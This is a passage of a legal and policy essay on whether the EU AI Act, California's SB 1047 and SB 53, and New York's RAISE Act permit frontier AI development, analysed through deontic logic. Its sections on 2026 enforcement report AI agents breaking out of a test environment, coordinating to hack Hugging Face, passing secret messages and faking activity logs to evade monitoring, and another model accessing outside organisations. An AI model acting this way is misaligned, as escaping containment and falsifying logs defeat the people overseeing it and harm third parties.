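Leaving something off Article 5's list of bans gives it only weak permission, since the same could be argued for everything else the list omits. But lawmakers did consider frontier models. Recital 110 describes risks from loss of control, from help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and from models "making copies of themselves". Lawmakers considered these risks and imposed duties instead of a ban, which comes close to strong permission in von Wright's sense. However, they considered and regulated the placing of such models on the market.

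When EU lawmakers added bans to the AI Act in 2026, they still restricted only the sale and use of AI systems. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the Act, prohibits AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. Providers break the ban if they sell a system for that purpose. They also break it if a system foreseeably and reproducibly produces such material because it lacks reasonable safeguards. The bans took effect on 2 December 2026. Lawmakers regarded these images as a form of sexual violence, but according to recital 12, the bans "should not prevent providers from developing the technical capabilities" to generate images and video.

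The Omnibus also postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. Although lawmakers amended the Act after two years of rapid progress in AI, they did not change how it treats training. They left Article 2(8), the duties on model providers and the Commission's power to withdraw models unchanged.

### How the model rules entered the bill

The Commission's original proposal, from April 2021, had no separate rules for general-purpose models. It regulated AI systems according to their intended purpose, which suited software for sorting job applications but not a model that can be used for many different tasks. Recital 26 of the final Act still reflects this design, summarising the Act's approach as bans, requirements for high-risk systems and transparency duties, without mentioning models.

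OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. The Council adopted its position on 6 December, according to European Sources Online. That position contained provisions on general-purpose AI systems, but governments had been drafting them for about a year, so ChatGPT's release did not prompt them. The release had far more influence on Parliament's position of 14 June 2023, which proposed specific duties for what Parliament called foundation models. Providers would have had to reduce foreseeable risks before release and register their models in an EU database.

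In November 2023, late in the negotiations, the governments of France, Germany and Italy, three of the EU's largest member states, opposed binding rules of this kind. They argued that the risks lay in how people applied AI, not in the technology itself, and proposed that developers regulate themselves through codes of conduct, initially without sanctions. The compromise that negotiators reached on 9 December kept binding duties but placed the heaviest ones only on models with systemic risk, and it gave codes of practice a large role in compliance.

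Parliament approved the Act on 13 March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions, and the Council followed on 21 May. The large majority was a mandate for the Act rather than for developing frontier models, because if Parliament had rejected the Act, companies would have gone on training and selling those models with fewer duties. In the British votes of 1990, by contrast, members who wanted to stop embryo research had a vote that would have stopped it.

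Neither the Commission's proposal nor the positions of Parliament and the Council contained a ban on frontier training or a licence for it. An individual member may have proposed one, since members tabled more than 3,000 amendments in committee in 2022. They had another opportunity in 2026, when Parliament's rules allowed a political group to request a vote on amendments to the Omnibus in place of the negotiated text, as the Council of the EU's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) notes. The text that Parliament adopted on 16 June also contained no ban or licence for frontier training.

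With few exceptions, only the Commission can propose EU legislation. Parliament can amend or reject a bill, but an MEP in Powell's position, unlike a British MP, could not have introduced one to stop frontier training.

### The Code of Practice

The Act leaves much of the detail to a voluntary code of practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. About a week later, the Commission adopted guidelines on which companies and models the duties cover, as described in DLA Piper's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). Companies can show that they meet their duties by following the Code or in some other way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the Code, but Meta declined to.

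Companies that sign the Code's chapter on safety and security promise to continue developing, selling or using a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. The Code therefore covers development, which the Act mostly does not, and a company might have to stop. But the company makes the judgement itself, under criteria that it largely sets, and it can decline to sign, so the Code does not provide a public decision about frontier training.

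The Omnibus left the Code with modest legal status. The original Act let the Commission formally approve a code and give it general validity across the EU. Lawmakers removed that power in 2026, explaining in recital 41 that codes have "limited legal effect" and create no presumption that a signatory complies with the law. The Commission must still assess whether a code is adequate and publish the result.

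### The power to withdraw a model

Article 93 allows the Commission to request that a provider restrict the sale of a model, withdraw it or recall it (Springlex, *Article 93 Power to request measures*, 2024). The Commission can also request measures to reduce a risk if an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern about the model. If a provider refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). A provider may instead offer to reduce the risk itself, and the Commission can make that commitment binding and close the matter (DATUREX, 2024).

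The Commission has a real power to refuse, since it can withdraw a model from the European market even after the developer has filed every document. The continued sale of frontier models in Europe is therefore partly a public choice, though Parliament has given that choice to the Commission. The power works poorly on models that anyone can download, because nobody can recall a file from thousands of private computers. Lawmakers acknowledged this difficulty in recital 112 and gave it as a reason for early notification. Withdrawing a model also does not stop the provider from training a successor.

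The Commission gained its enforcement powers over model providers on 2 August 2026. The unit responsible for evaluating models had 36 staff at the time (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). That is few people to check companies that spend billions of dollars a quarter on computing. In the Omnibus, lawmakers added a requirement that the AI Office receive adequate resources, subject to the budget.

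The first test of the rules had already come in July, when OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. 高 (2026) reported in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* that Brando Benifei, one of the MEPs who steered the Act through Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of this from a company blog post. He wanted the AI Office to use its powers more actively.

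On 24 August the Office sent its first formal requests for information (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). The requests went to more than thirty providers; some concerned copyright and transparency, and others the safety of the most advanced models (TIC's en la Web, *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act*, 2026). On 11 September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, told journalists that "in extreme cases" the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026). By early December, requests for information were still the only publicly reported uses of the new powers, and no model had been withdrawn.

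The AI Office sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's incidents, in which Anthropic's model had gained access to three outside organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reports that the Office did so after deciding that the documents the companies had volunteered were insufficient, and that legal experts dispute whether the Act applies. Under Article 2(8), a developer can argue that testing a model not yet on the market falls outside the Act. The exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but that phrase normally refers to planned trials, and the agent's break-in at Hugging Face was unplanned. If the developers are right, the Commission can order a released model off the market but has no equivalent power over a more dangerous one that is still in testing.

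## California: the vetoed SB 1047 and the enacted SB 53

California's Legislature has passed two bills on frontier AI, both by state Senator Scott Wiener. SB 1047 would have made it illegal to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass harm, but Governor Newsom vetoed it in 2024. SB 53, which he signed a year later, requires developers to disclose how they manage catastrophic risk and leaves them to decide whether to train and release their models. Unlike the European Commission, California officials have no power under SB 53 to withdraw a model from sale.

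### What SB 1047 would have banned

SB 1047 covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. Before training one, a developer would have had to write a safety protocol, protect the model against theft, and be able to promptly shut down the training run and every copy of the model under its control. The developer would also have had to hire an outside auditor every year.

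SB 1047's main prohibition would have barred developers from offering a model to customers or the public if there was an unreasonable risk that the model would cause or materially enable a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The prohibition exempted training and testing. Even the stricter of California's two bills would therefore have let a company that took the required precautions build a model too dangerous to release.

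Under SB 1047, the developer would have applied the bill's standard itself, and no official would have judged a model before its release. The developer would also have sent its safety plans to the state attorney general. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), the attorney general could have held the developer liable if a model under its control caused harm or imminently threatened public safety. Mowshowitz, in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, summed up most of the bill's demands as "have a policy at all, tell us what it is and then follow it". The ban on unreasonably risky releases went further, since a company could have broken it while fully following its own policy.

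The Senate first passed SB 1047 by 32 votes to 1 in May 2024, according to the advocacy site California Compute. The Assembly passed it by 41 to 9 on 28 August, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*. Forty-one is a bare majority of the Assembly's 80 seats, although members can add their votes after the first count. Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) reported that Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, while Anthropic and Elon Musk cautiously supported it. Eight of California's members of Congress also wrote to Newsom against the bill and called the concerns behind it "hypothetical", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

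Legislators who voted for SB 1047 voted for new duties and a limited ban. If they had all voted against it, companies would have gone on as before, just as they would have if the European Parliament had rejected the AI Act.

### What the veto decided

Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, objected mainly to how the bill chose which models to regulate. It covered only the largest and most expensive models, which he thought could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. It also applied strict standards to a large model's most basic functions, whether or not the model was used in a high-risk setting. He wanted rules based on evidence about what AI systems can do, and he worried about "curtailing the very innovation that fuels advancement". He also noted that California is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies.

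When Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he rejected one way of preventing unreasonably dangerous releases, but he did not decide that companies could make them. One could argue that the veto was itself a permission, because he considered a rule against such releases and refused to make it law. That resembles von Wright's description of an authority that considers an act and decides to permit it. But Newsom wrote that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe" and that developers must adopt safety protocols, and he rejected the view that California had no part to play.

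The veto left the law unchanged. Frontier development still had weak permission, and a developer whose carelessness injured someone could still be sued for negligence. Wiener complained that companies building an extremely powerful technology now "face no binding restrictions" from American policymakers. His complaint overlooked negligence law but described the statutes fairly.

The veto is also hard to treat as a democratic mandate for anything. Newsom had won a statewide election, but he was overruling majorities in both houses. The Legislature could have overridden him with a two-thirds vote in each house (54 votes in the Assembly), but it had not overridden any governor in more than forty years. Frontier training would have remained legal even if the Legislature had overridden the veto.

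### From the veto to SB 53

When Newsom vetoed the bill, he announced a panel of experts that included Fei-Fei Li of Stanford and Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley. They published the final version of the *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* on 17 June 2025. They did not endorse any specific legislation, as Wiener's office acknowledged, but they recommended a "trust, but verify" approach in which companies would design and disclose their own safety practices and others would check.

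Three weeks later Wiener added these ideas to SB 53, which until then had mostly concerned whistleblowers and public computing. His office called the result a "transparency requirement for the largest AI companies" in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* (2025). Winshell (2025) reported in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that industry lobbying then weakened the bill. SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut down their models. Amendments to SB 53 described in a July 2025 analysis for the California Assembly would have required them only to disclose whether they could, and the enacted law does not mention shutdown. The same amendments set the revenue threshold for a large company at $100 million, which the enacted law raised to $500 million.

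The Assembly passed SB 53 on 12 September 2025. A California Senate analysis gives an early count of 45 to 7, while FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence models* lists 59 members in favour. The Senate agreed to the Assembly's amendments the next day by 29 to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53*.

Three advocacy groups sponsored SB 53: Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project. Anthropic supported it, although it preferred federal rules. CalMatters reported in *Require AI to test for 'catastrophic' risk* that OpenAI, the Chamber of Commerce and the trade group TechNet opposed the bill and asked for a national policy instead. Encode told CalMatters that the governor's office had helped shape the final amendments. The two sides disagreed about which government should regulate developers and how heavily. Neither passing nor rejecting the bill would have stopped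 frontier development.

The people who signed and promoted SB 53 did not claim that it settled whether companies should build frontier AI. Newsom's office said the law "builds public trust as this emerging technology rapidly evolves" (quoted by the law firm Morrison Foerster, 2025). According to the Future of Privacy Forum, Newsom called it a blueprint for other states in his signing statement. When he vetoed SB 1047 a year earlier, he had worried that the public would trust a law too much.

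*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes SB 53 as a way to gather evidence about AI risks for later policy. It calls the law "a critical first step" and says it should not be the final chapter. One co-author, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, also helped lead the governor's panel, so the paper is partly an account by the people who designed the approach. It is still reasonable evidence of their intent, and because people usually gather evidence before making a decision, it suggests that SB 53 left the later policy undecided.

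### What the law requires

In the findings that open the enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53*, legislators found that California leads the world in AI and that the technology could bring advances in medicine, wildfire prevention and climate science. They also warned that advanced systems could pose catastrophic risks from hacking, biological attacks and loss of control unless companies develop them with "careful diligence and reasonable precaution". They ended by stating that collective safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care in their development and deployment of frontier models".

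A "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without supervision, or escaping control. Losses in share value do not count as property damage.

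The heaviest duties apply to large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must write, publish and comply with a frontier AI framework covering ten topics, such as how they identify dangerous capabilities, reduce the risks and prevent the theft of unreleased models. The law does not set a standard for any of these. According to an analysis for the California Assembly, developers only have to explain "whether and how" they assess and manage catastrophic risks. In the law's findings, the legislature acknowledges that the major developers were already publishing such frameworks voluntarily.

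Still, the duty to comply has some force. If a company writes that it will not release a model that can help a novice make a pathogen, releasing one violates state law. The company can avoid a violation by first loosening that commitment in its framework, and it has 30 days after the change to publish the new version with a justification.

When a developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish a transparency report with basic facts such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. Large developers must also summarize their risk assessments and state how much outside evaluators were involved. Developers may publish the report when they release the model, so the duty is weaker than registration, which would require them to file something before acting.

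Companies can use a powerful model internally for months before anyone outside sees it. SB 53 addresses some aspects of this internal use that the European rules leave uncertain. Large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. They must do this every three months unless they choose another reasonable schedule.

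Developers must also report a "critical safety incident" to the Office within 15 days of discovering it, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Most of the listed incidents involve death, injury or a catastrophe that has already happened. The exception is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

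A large developer faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation if it fails to publish a required document, makes a misleading statement, fails to report an incident or breaks its own framework. Only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic was spending about $1 million on computing every 15 minutes. Frontier developers below the revenue threshold must also publish basic transparency reports and report incidents, but the penalty clause does not apply to them.

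### Who can refuse a model

Under SB 53, the Office of Emergency Services reviews incident reports, the Department of Technology recommends changes to the definitions, and the Attorney General seeks penalties. None of them can use the law to order a company to stop training a model or to keep one off the market. A judge cannot use it to block a release either, because the only injunctions it provides for protect whistleblowers from retaliation.

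The framework's ten topics include how a developer reviews its risk assessments when it decides whether to release a frontier model or use it widely inside the company. This is the closest the text comes to stating who decides, and it implies that the developer does. The more natural reading is that companies already had this power and legislators asked them to document how they used it, just as a law that makes landlords record why they reject tenants does not give landlords the right to choose tenants. A supporter of the authorization reading could say instead that legislators assigned the decision to companies in this provision.

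### Other remedies, local laws and public computing

Section 5(c) of SB 53 is a savings clause, under which the act's duties add to those in other laws and "do not limit any rights or remedies under existing law". A developer therefore cannot defeat a negligence claim merely by showing that it followed its framework. The Attorney General can also still use other statutes, including California's unfair competition law, which lets a court order a business to stop an unlawful practice. If a court ever halts a frontier model in California, it will probably do so under a law that is not specific to AI.

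Section 5(c) is good evidence that legislators did not give developers immunity. It is weaker evidence that they did not give permission, because people can have permission to do something and still be liable for the harm it causes. The state permits a licensed driver to drive, for example, but the driver can still have to pay damages for hitting a cyclist.

Section 5(f), the bar on local laws, supports the view that SB 53 authorizes frontier development, because it stops cities from refusing that development on the ground most relevant to it, catastrophic risk. The bar applies only to local laws that specifically concern how frontier developers manage that risk. If San Francisco's supervisors banned frontier training in the city because they feared losing control of a model, SB 53 would almost certainly defeat the ban. The supervisors could still reject a data centre because of its noise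 or water use, and perhaps restrict AI to protect jobs, since neither rule would concern catastrophic risk.

Section 5(f)'s preemption of local rules is the best evidence in SB 53 for the authorization reading, because legislators who only wanted more disclosure had no need to restrict cities. But the clause moves the power to refuse development from cities to the state without abolishing it, and the Legislature could still ban frontier training next year. Cities also lose little in practice, since a company with offices in San Francisco can train its models in a data centre in another state. The clause prevents a patchwork of local rules, which is a common aim of state laws on many kinds of business.

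SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it, and some members of Congress have tried to use federal law against it. It also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal body, so a federal agency could exempt a developer from some of California's conditions by signing a contract with it.

The law promotes AI most directly in its provisions on CalCompute, a proposed public computing cluster. They set up a group of 14 people from universities, labour organisations and elsewhere to plan a cluster that "advances the development and deployment" of safe, ethical, equitable and sustainable AI. This goes beyond permitting AI development to encouraging it. But the cluster would mainly serve academics and other public-interest researchers, and the law does not provide for training frontier models on it. The law also provides no money, so these provisions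 take effect only if the Legislature funds them. Even then, the group's job is to write a report and dissolve.

### Models below the threshold

According to Kaplan's figures, most Claude models released in 2026 fall below the statutory threshold, which is a problem for any theory about what SB 53 permits.

The statutory count includes later training as well as the original run. If a developer trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and then uses another 2 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning, the total of 1.1 × 10^26 makes it a frontier model. Anthropic counts the same way. The statute does not mention computing used for experiments, or for a separate model whose outputs become training data. As companies find more efficient methods, they can shift effort from the training that counts to this other work.

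A company that has trained a single model above the threshold is a frontier developer, but most of its duties apply only to its frontier models. It does not have to publish a transparency report for a smaller model, and the law encourages but does not require it to report incidents involving smaller models. The whistleblower rules, however, protect safety staff who report catastrophic risks from the company's foundation models of any size.

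SB 53 regulates frontier AI models without authorizing them. It does not cover a Claude model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations and puts almost no conditions on it, yet that model is as legal as a larger one. If SB 53 permitted models by regulating them, the smaller model would have no permission. It is legal because no rule prohibits it. Larger models were legal for the same reason before SB 53, and nothing in the statute replaced that basis with a grant of permission.

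A better reply is that legislators may have deliberately permitted smaller models by drawing the line where they did. They wrote in the findings that they wanted to follow the frontier "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier", so they did think about models below the threshold and chose to leave them alone. This reply is plausible for a start-up with a modest model but weak for Anthropic, which is neither small nor behind the frontier. The legislators seem to have assumed that the most capable models would be above the threshold, so they cannot have decided to exempt any that fell below it.

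The problem also weakens the claim that SB 53 merely sets conditions on frontier development, because the law barely constrains many of the leading models of 2026. Newsom had warned about relying on size in his veto message, but he then signed a law with the same threshold of 10^26 operations. The Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definition by 1 January 2027, but only the Legislature can change it. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said the company had called 10^26 a starting point when it backed SB 53 and had been recommending 10^25 since June 2026. He expected the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors.

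### The law's first year

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Its first serious test was the OpenAI breakout that also tested the European rules. Mission Local reported that about 1,200 AI agents found a message board where they could communicate, and that some 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the hearing that it was unclear "if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

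Snow's conclusion is debatable. Nobody died and the damage was far below $1 billion, so most of the definition did not apply. But the agents left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs, which looks like deceiving the developer to get around its monitoring. The law excludes deception during an evaluation only if the evaluation was "designed to elicit this behavior". As KQED put it, OpenAI had told the models to hack but not "to leave the building", and nobody has suggested that it was testing whether they would falsify logs. It is harder to say whether the deception showed a materially increased catastrophic risk, though state officials evidently thought it did not.

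McCandlish instead said that the compute threshold had kept the incident outside the rules. But he also said that Anthropic does not know how much computing other developers use, so he was in a poor position to know whether OpenAI's models fell below the threshold. If he is right, SB 1047 would not have covered the incident either, since its threshold was the same number of operations until 2027. Wiener believes that SB 1047 would have covered the hack. Its definition of a reportable incident was broader and included some autonomous behaviour that nobody had asked for, but the definition applied only if the models met the threshold.

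By late August OpenAI, which had opposed both bills, was asking California to strengthen SB 53 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation in September and then subpoenaed the company for details of its security (Duball, *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*). In November he sued, alleging that OpenAI's lack of safeguards led to the hack (CalMatters, 2026, *California is suing OpenAI over its 'rogue' AI agent hack*). The suit shows that California's government believes it can challenge a developer's conduct even though the Legislature has regulated it. It does not show whether the state has approved frontier development, because a state could approve it and still bring such a case, just as it can prosecute a licensed driver.

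Wiener joined other lawmakers on 3 September in calling for slower frontier development, but he did not ask for a full pause. "I think the genie is out of the bottle," he told Mission Local, pointing to the many models, often developed abroad, that anyone can download. If legislators believed this when they passed SB 53 in 2025, they may not have thought they had a real option to refuse, which democratic authorization requires. The downloadable models are a good reason to doubt that California could stop AI everywhere, but a weaker reason to think it could not stop or slow the companies within its jurisdiction.

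On 7 December 2026, California legislators introduced several new AI bills, as Mowshowitz (2026) reported in *RTFB*. Bauer-Kahan's AB 1 would build on SB 53. Senator Josh Becker's SB 27 would limit the computing power that companies use for AI research and could cap how fast capabilities advance, with the government adjusting the limits over time. SB 11 would impose an outright moratorium. If SB 11 reaches the floor, legislators will vote on whether frontier AI development should continue at all, which they did not do with SB 1047 or SB 53.

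## New York's RAISE Act

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act with a ban on unreasonably dangerous releases, on the understanding that legislators would soon repeal the ban. Governor Newsom had vetoed a similar ban in California. In early 2026, New York's legislators replaced the ban with provisions modelled on California's SB 53. They also added section 1428, which forbids large companies to develop frontier models in the state unless they have filed a statement and paid a share of the regulator's costs. The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

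### The bill of June 2025

State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Alex Bores sponsored the original bill, which both houses passed on 12 June 2025. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) prohibited a large developer from deploying a frontier model "if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Critical harm meant death or serious injury to at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion of damage. It had to result from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from a model acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a person did it.

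Deployment included a company's own use of a model, except to train, develop or evaluate models. The ban would therefore have applied to a company that used a dangerous model internally for other purposes, but companies could still have built one, as they could have under California's SB 1047.

*New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026), by the policy-tracking firm MultiState, describes the ban as covering models that the developer itself determined to be too risky. The bill's wording was stricter because it did not mention the developer's opinion, so a court could have found a risk unreasonable after the developer had judged it acceptable. The attorney general could have sued for up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. No official would have approved models in advance, but the attorney general could have asked a court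 for an injunction to halt a release before anyone was hurt.

In the New York State Senate's *Sen. Gounardes’ AI Safety Bill Passes the State Senate* (2025), a statement issued the day the bill passed, Gounardes said that the bill "ensures AI can flourish" and compared its safeguards to seatbelts and airbags.

### How a chapter amendment works

New York calls each law enacted in a given year a chapter. When a governor dislikes part of a bill that has passed, she can negotiate a chapter amendment with legislative leaders and the bill's sponsors. She signs the original bill with a memo outlining the agreed changes, and the sponsors promise to pass a second bill in the next session that makes those changes.

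*Everything You Ever Wanted to Know About “Chapter Amendments”* (2023), by the civic group Reinvent Albany, concludes that such a deal "depends on a handshake" and is not legally binding. A handful of officials change a bill in private in December, after the 213-member legislature passed it in June. John Kaehny, the group's executive director, told New York Focus that the practice makes the state capital less accountable to the public (*How the Governor Upends Bills Before Signing Them*, 2024).

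Hochul used the procedure to replace nearly all of the RAISE Act. In December 2025 she proposed swapping its entire text for the language of SB 53, as Lapowsky reported in *New York’s governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act*. According to MultiState, she reportedly threatened to veto the bill otherwise. The sponsors accepted most of California's text but won several additions, including a dedicated office in the Department of Financial Services, the state's banking and insurance regulator.

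Hochul objected in her approval message that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", as quoted by the lawyers Berman and Oberfield (2025). Bores blamed pressure from large technology companies, according to Fox News' *Dem state lawmakers blame big tech pressure*. Both explanations may be true, since a company's lawyers would likely lobby against an unspecific ban.

These are the main differences between the two texts:

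| | Passed in June 2025 | Signed in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Deploying a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Forbidden | No specific rule |
| Developers with the heaviest duties | Those that have spent over $100 million on computing to train frontier models | Frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue |
| Smaller models distilled from frontier models | Covered if the computing cost over $5 million | Covered only above 10^26 operations |
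| Deadline for reporting safety incidents | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalties | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Injunctions | Available to the attorney general | Not provided for |
| Filing required in order to develop | None | Disclosure statement and share of costs |

The change on distilled models matters more now than it did then. Distillation means using a large model, or its outputs, to train a smaller one with similar abilities. The June text would have covered some capable models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, but the final text, like SB 53, does not.

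### Two votes of 58 to 1

The Senate passed the June bill by 58 votes to 1, with Jeremy Cooney against. According to the transcript in the New York State Senate's *Regular Session* (2025), only Gounardes spoke. He told senators that the most powerful AI could cause "incredible harm and destruction" and that companies were not required to write a safety plan. He did not mention the ban on deployment. *RTFB the RAISE Act*, a defence of the bill, says that the bill had a floor debate and spent months in public view, and that New York bills do not normally get public hearings. Since no one else spoke in the Senate, any floor debate on the final bill must have been in the Assembly.

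On 28 January 2026 the Senate passed the replacement, S8828, by the same margin. The transcript in the New York State Senate's *Regular Session* (2026) records one vote against, from Senator Mark Walczyk, and no speeches. The secretary announced the bill only as an act "to amend the General Business Law", during a long run of bills that amended laws from the year before. Cooney, who cast the only opposing vote in June, was presiding. The Assembly passed S8828 on 11 March and Hochul signed it on 27 March, according to BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828*.

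Hochul signed the original bill on 19 December 2025, and it was to take effect 90 days later, on 19 March 2026. The replacement moved that date to 2027, but she did not sign it until 27 March. Read literally, the two texts made it illegal for about a week to deploy an unreasonably dangerous frontier model in New York.

If New York's legislators had rejected S8828, the ban on unreasonably risky deployment would have remained law, because the deal with Hochul was only an informal agreement. Rejecting the EU or California legislation would only have left companies with fewer duties.

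Even so, this vote doesn't seem comparable to the British one on embryo research. British MPs had a free vote on a question that everyone in the chamber understood. New York's senators were carrying out a deal their leaders had made, and breaking it would have made the next deal harder to get. They approved the ban and its repeal by identical margins seven months apart, and no senator explained why the ban should go. Keeping the ban would not have stopped anyone from training a model.

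### What repealing the ban decided

The repeal is nonetheless better evidence of permission than anything in SB 53. Von Wright's strong permission requires an authority to have considered an act and decided to permit it. New York's legislators considered risky deployment closely enough to prohibit it, then lifted the prohibition. If a town council takes down a "No swimming" sign, people will reasonably conclude they may swim.

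That conclusion is weaker if the council removed the sign because nobody could agree where the swimming area began, and left the general water safety rules in place. Hochul similarly complained about how the bill was drafted and did not defend unreasonably risky releases. If Bores is right that she was responding to lobbying, that still does not mean she judged such releases acceptable.

The final Act also leaves the general rules in place. Its savings clause, section 1424, is like the one in SB 53 and almost identical to the one in the June bill. Courts already apply roughly the same "unreasonable risk" standard in negligence cases, and a company that carelessly releases a dangerous model can still be liable to the people it injures. The company may also violate its own frontier AI framework, which the Act requires it to follow.

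Legislators therefore left risky deployment to other law, which is weaker in one important respect because negligence claims normally require an injury. The June text let the attorney general act on the risk itself, which is more useful when the injury would be a hundred deaths. A supporter of the authorization reading can fairly reply that legislators accepted a greater chance of risky deployment when they knowingly gave up the power to prevent it. But they did not tell companies that such deployment was permitted.

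### What section 1428 requires

Section 1428 of the final text, published by the New York State Senate, is the addition that looks most like a licence. It provides that "no large frontier developer may develop, deploy, or operate a frontier model" unless it has filed a current disclosure statement and paid its share of the office's costs. The rule applies even if only part of that activity takes place in New York.

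This is stronger language than anything in SB 53, which nowhere makes development itself unlawful. But the statement only has to give the company's names and addresses, three contacts and a list of its major owners. A privately held company must list everyone who holds at least 5% or did in the past five years, while a publicly traded company must list only holders of at least 50%, and many will have none. The company does not have to disclose anything in the statement about what the model can do or whether it is safe.

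The company must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the information changes materially or the model changes hands. It must also pay a proportionate share of what the state spends administering the Act. The office then publishes a list of the companies that have filed.

Some developers can start training without filing. A company becomes a frontier developer only when it has begun training a frontier model, so a newcomer has no duty to file before its first run begins. A company with less than $500 million in revenue in the previous year has no duty to file at all. A developer that trains in Texas could probably wait to file until it wanted to deploy or operate the model in New York.

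If a company fails to file, files false information or fails to pay, the office can impose penalties after notice and a hearing. The penalty for a missing or false statement is $1,000 a day. Over a year, that is $365,000, less than 0.1% of the section's $500 million revenue threshold. A company that has not paid also owes the unpaid amount.

The penalties in section 1427 are larger. They cover the same failures that SB 53 penalises, including failing to transmit a required document, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A disclosure statement is arguably a required document, so these penalties may also apply to a missing one.

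The wording of section 1428 could also matter in court. Under section 63(12) of New York's Executive Law, the attorney general can ask a judge to stop a business from repeatedly or persistently breaking the law. Because the Act forbids operating a frontier model without a statement, a judge might well order a company that kept doing so to stop. The company could then file the form, pay and resume operating the model.

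### Registration or a licence

Section 1428 creates a registration scheme rather than a licence, because nothing in the Act lets the office turn down a complete filing. The section sets no test for applicants and no procedure for approving, suspending or revoking a statement. The office prescribes the form and can presumably return an incomplete one, but it cannot refuse a company because people fear its model.

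If the office used its rulemaking power to ban unsafe models, it would probably lose in court. Section 1429 lets the office adopt rules to implement the Act and consider "additional reporting or publication requirements", such as making companies send it their frameworks. These examples all concern information. In *Boreali v. Axelrod* (1987), New York's highest court struck down statewide restrictions on indoor smoking because health officials had made policy choices that belonged to the legislature.

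The office has discretion over one small matter, how often large developers report on catastrophic risk from internal use. As in California, they must report every three months or on another reasonable schedule, but in New York the office has to agree to the other schedule. It can therefore refuse to let a company report less often, but it can't stop the company from building the model.

Section 1428 sounds like a prohibition with an exception, while the duty to publish a framework sounds like an instruction. In standard deontic logic they have the same form. Let F stand for "the company develops a frontier model in New York" and D for "the company has filed and paid". Section 1428 forbids the combination of F and not D:

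O(not (F and not D))

"Not (F and not D)" is logically equivalent to "F → D", so the rule is O(F → D). The duty to publish a framework, O(F → P), has the same form. Neither implies that the company may develop anything, for the reasons given earlier.

The duty to publish and section 1428 differ slightly when written with the two-place operator. The duty to publish is most naturally O(P | F), meaning that given that the company develops, it ought to publish. Section 1428 reads more like O(not F | not D), meaning that given that the company has not filed, it ought not to develop. A company that has failed to publish should therefore publish, while one that has failed to file should stop developing until it has filed. This difference does not create a permission to develop, because a legislature could consistently adopt both rules and also ban frontier development altogether.

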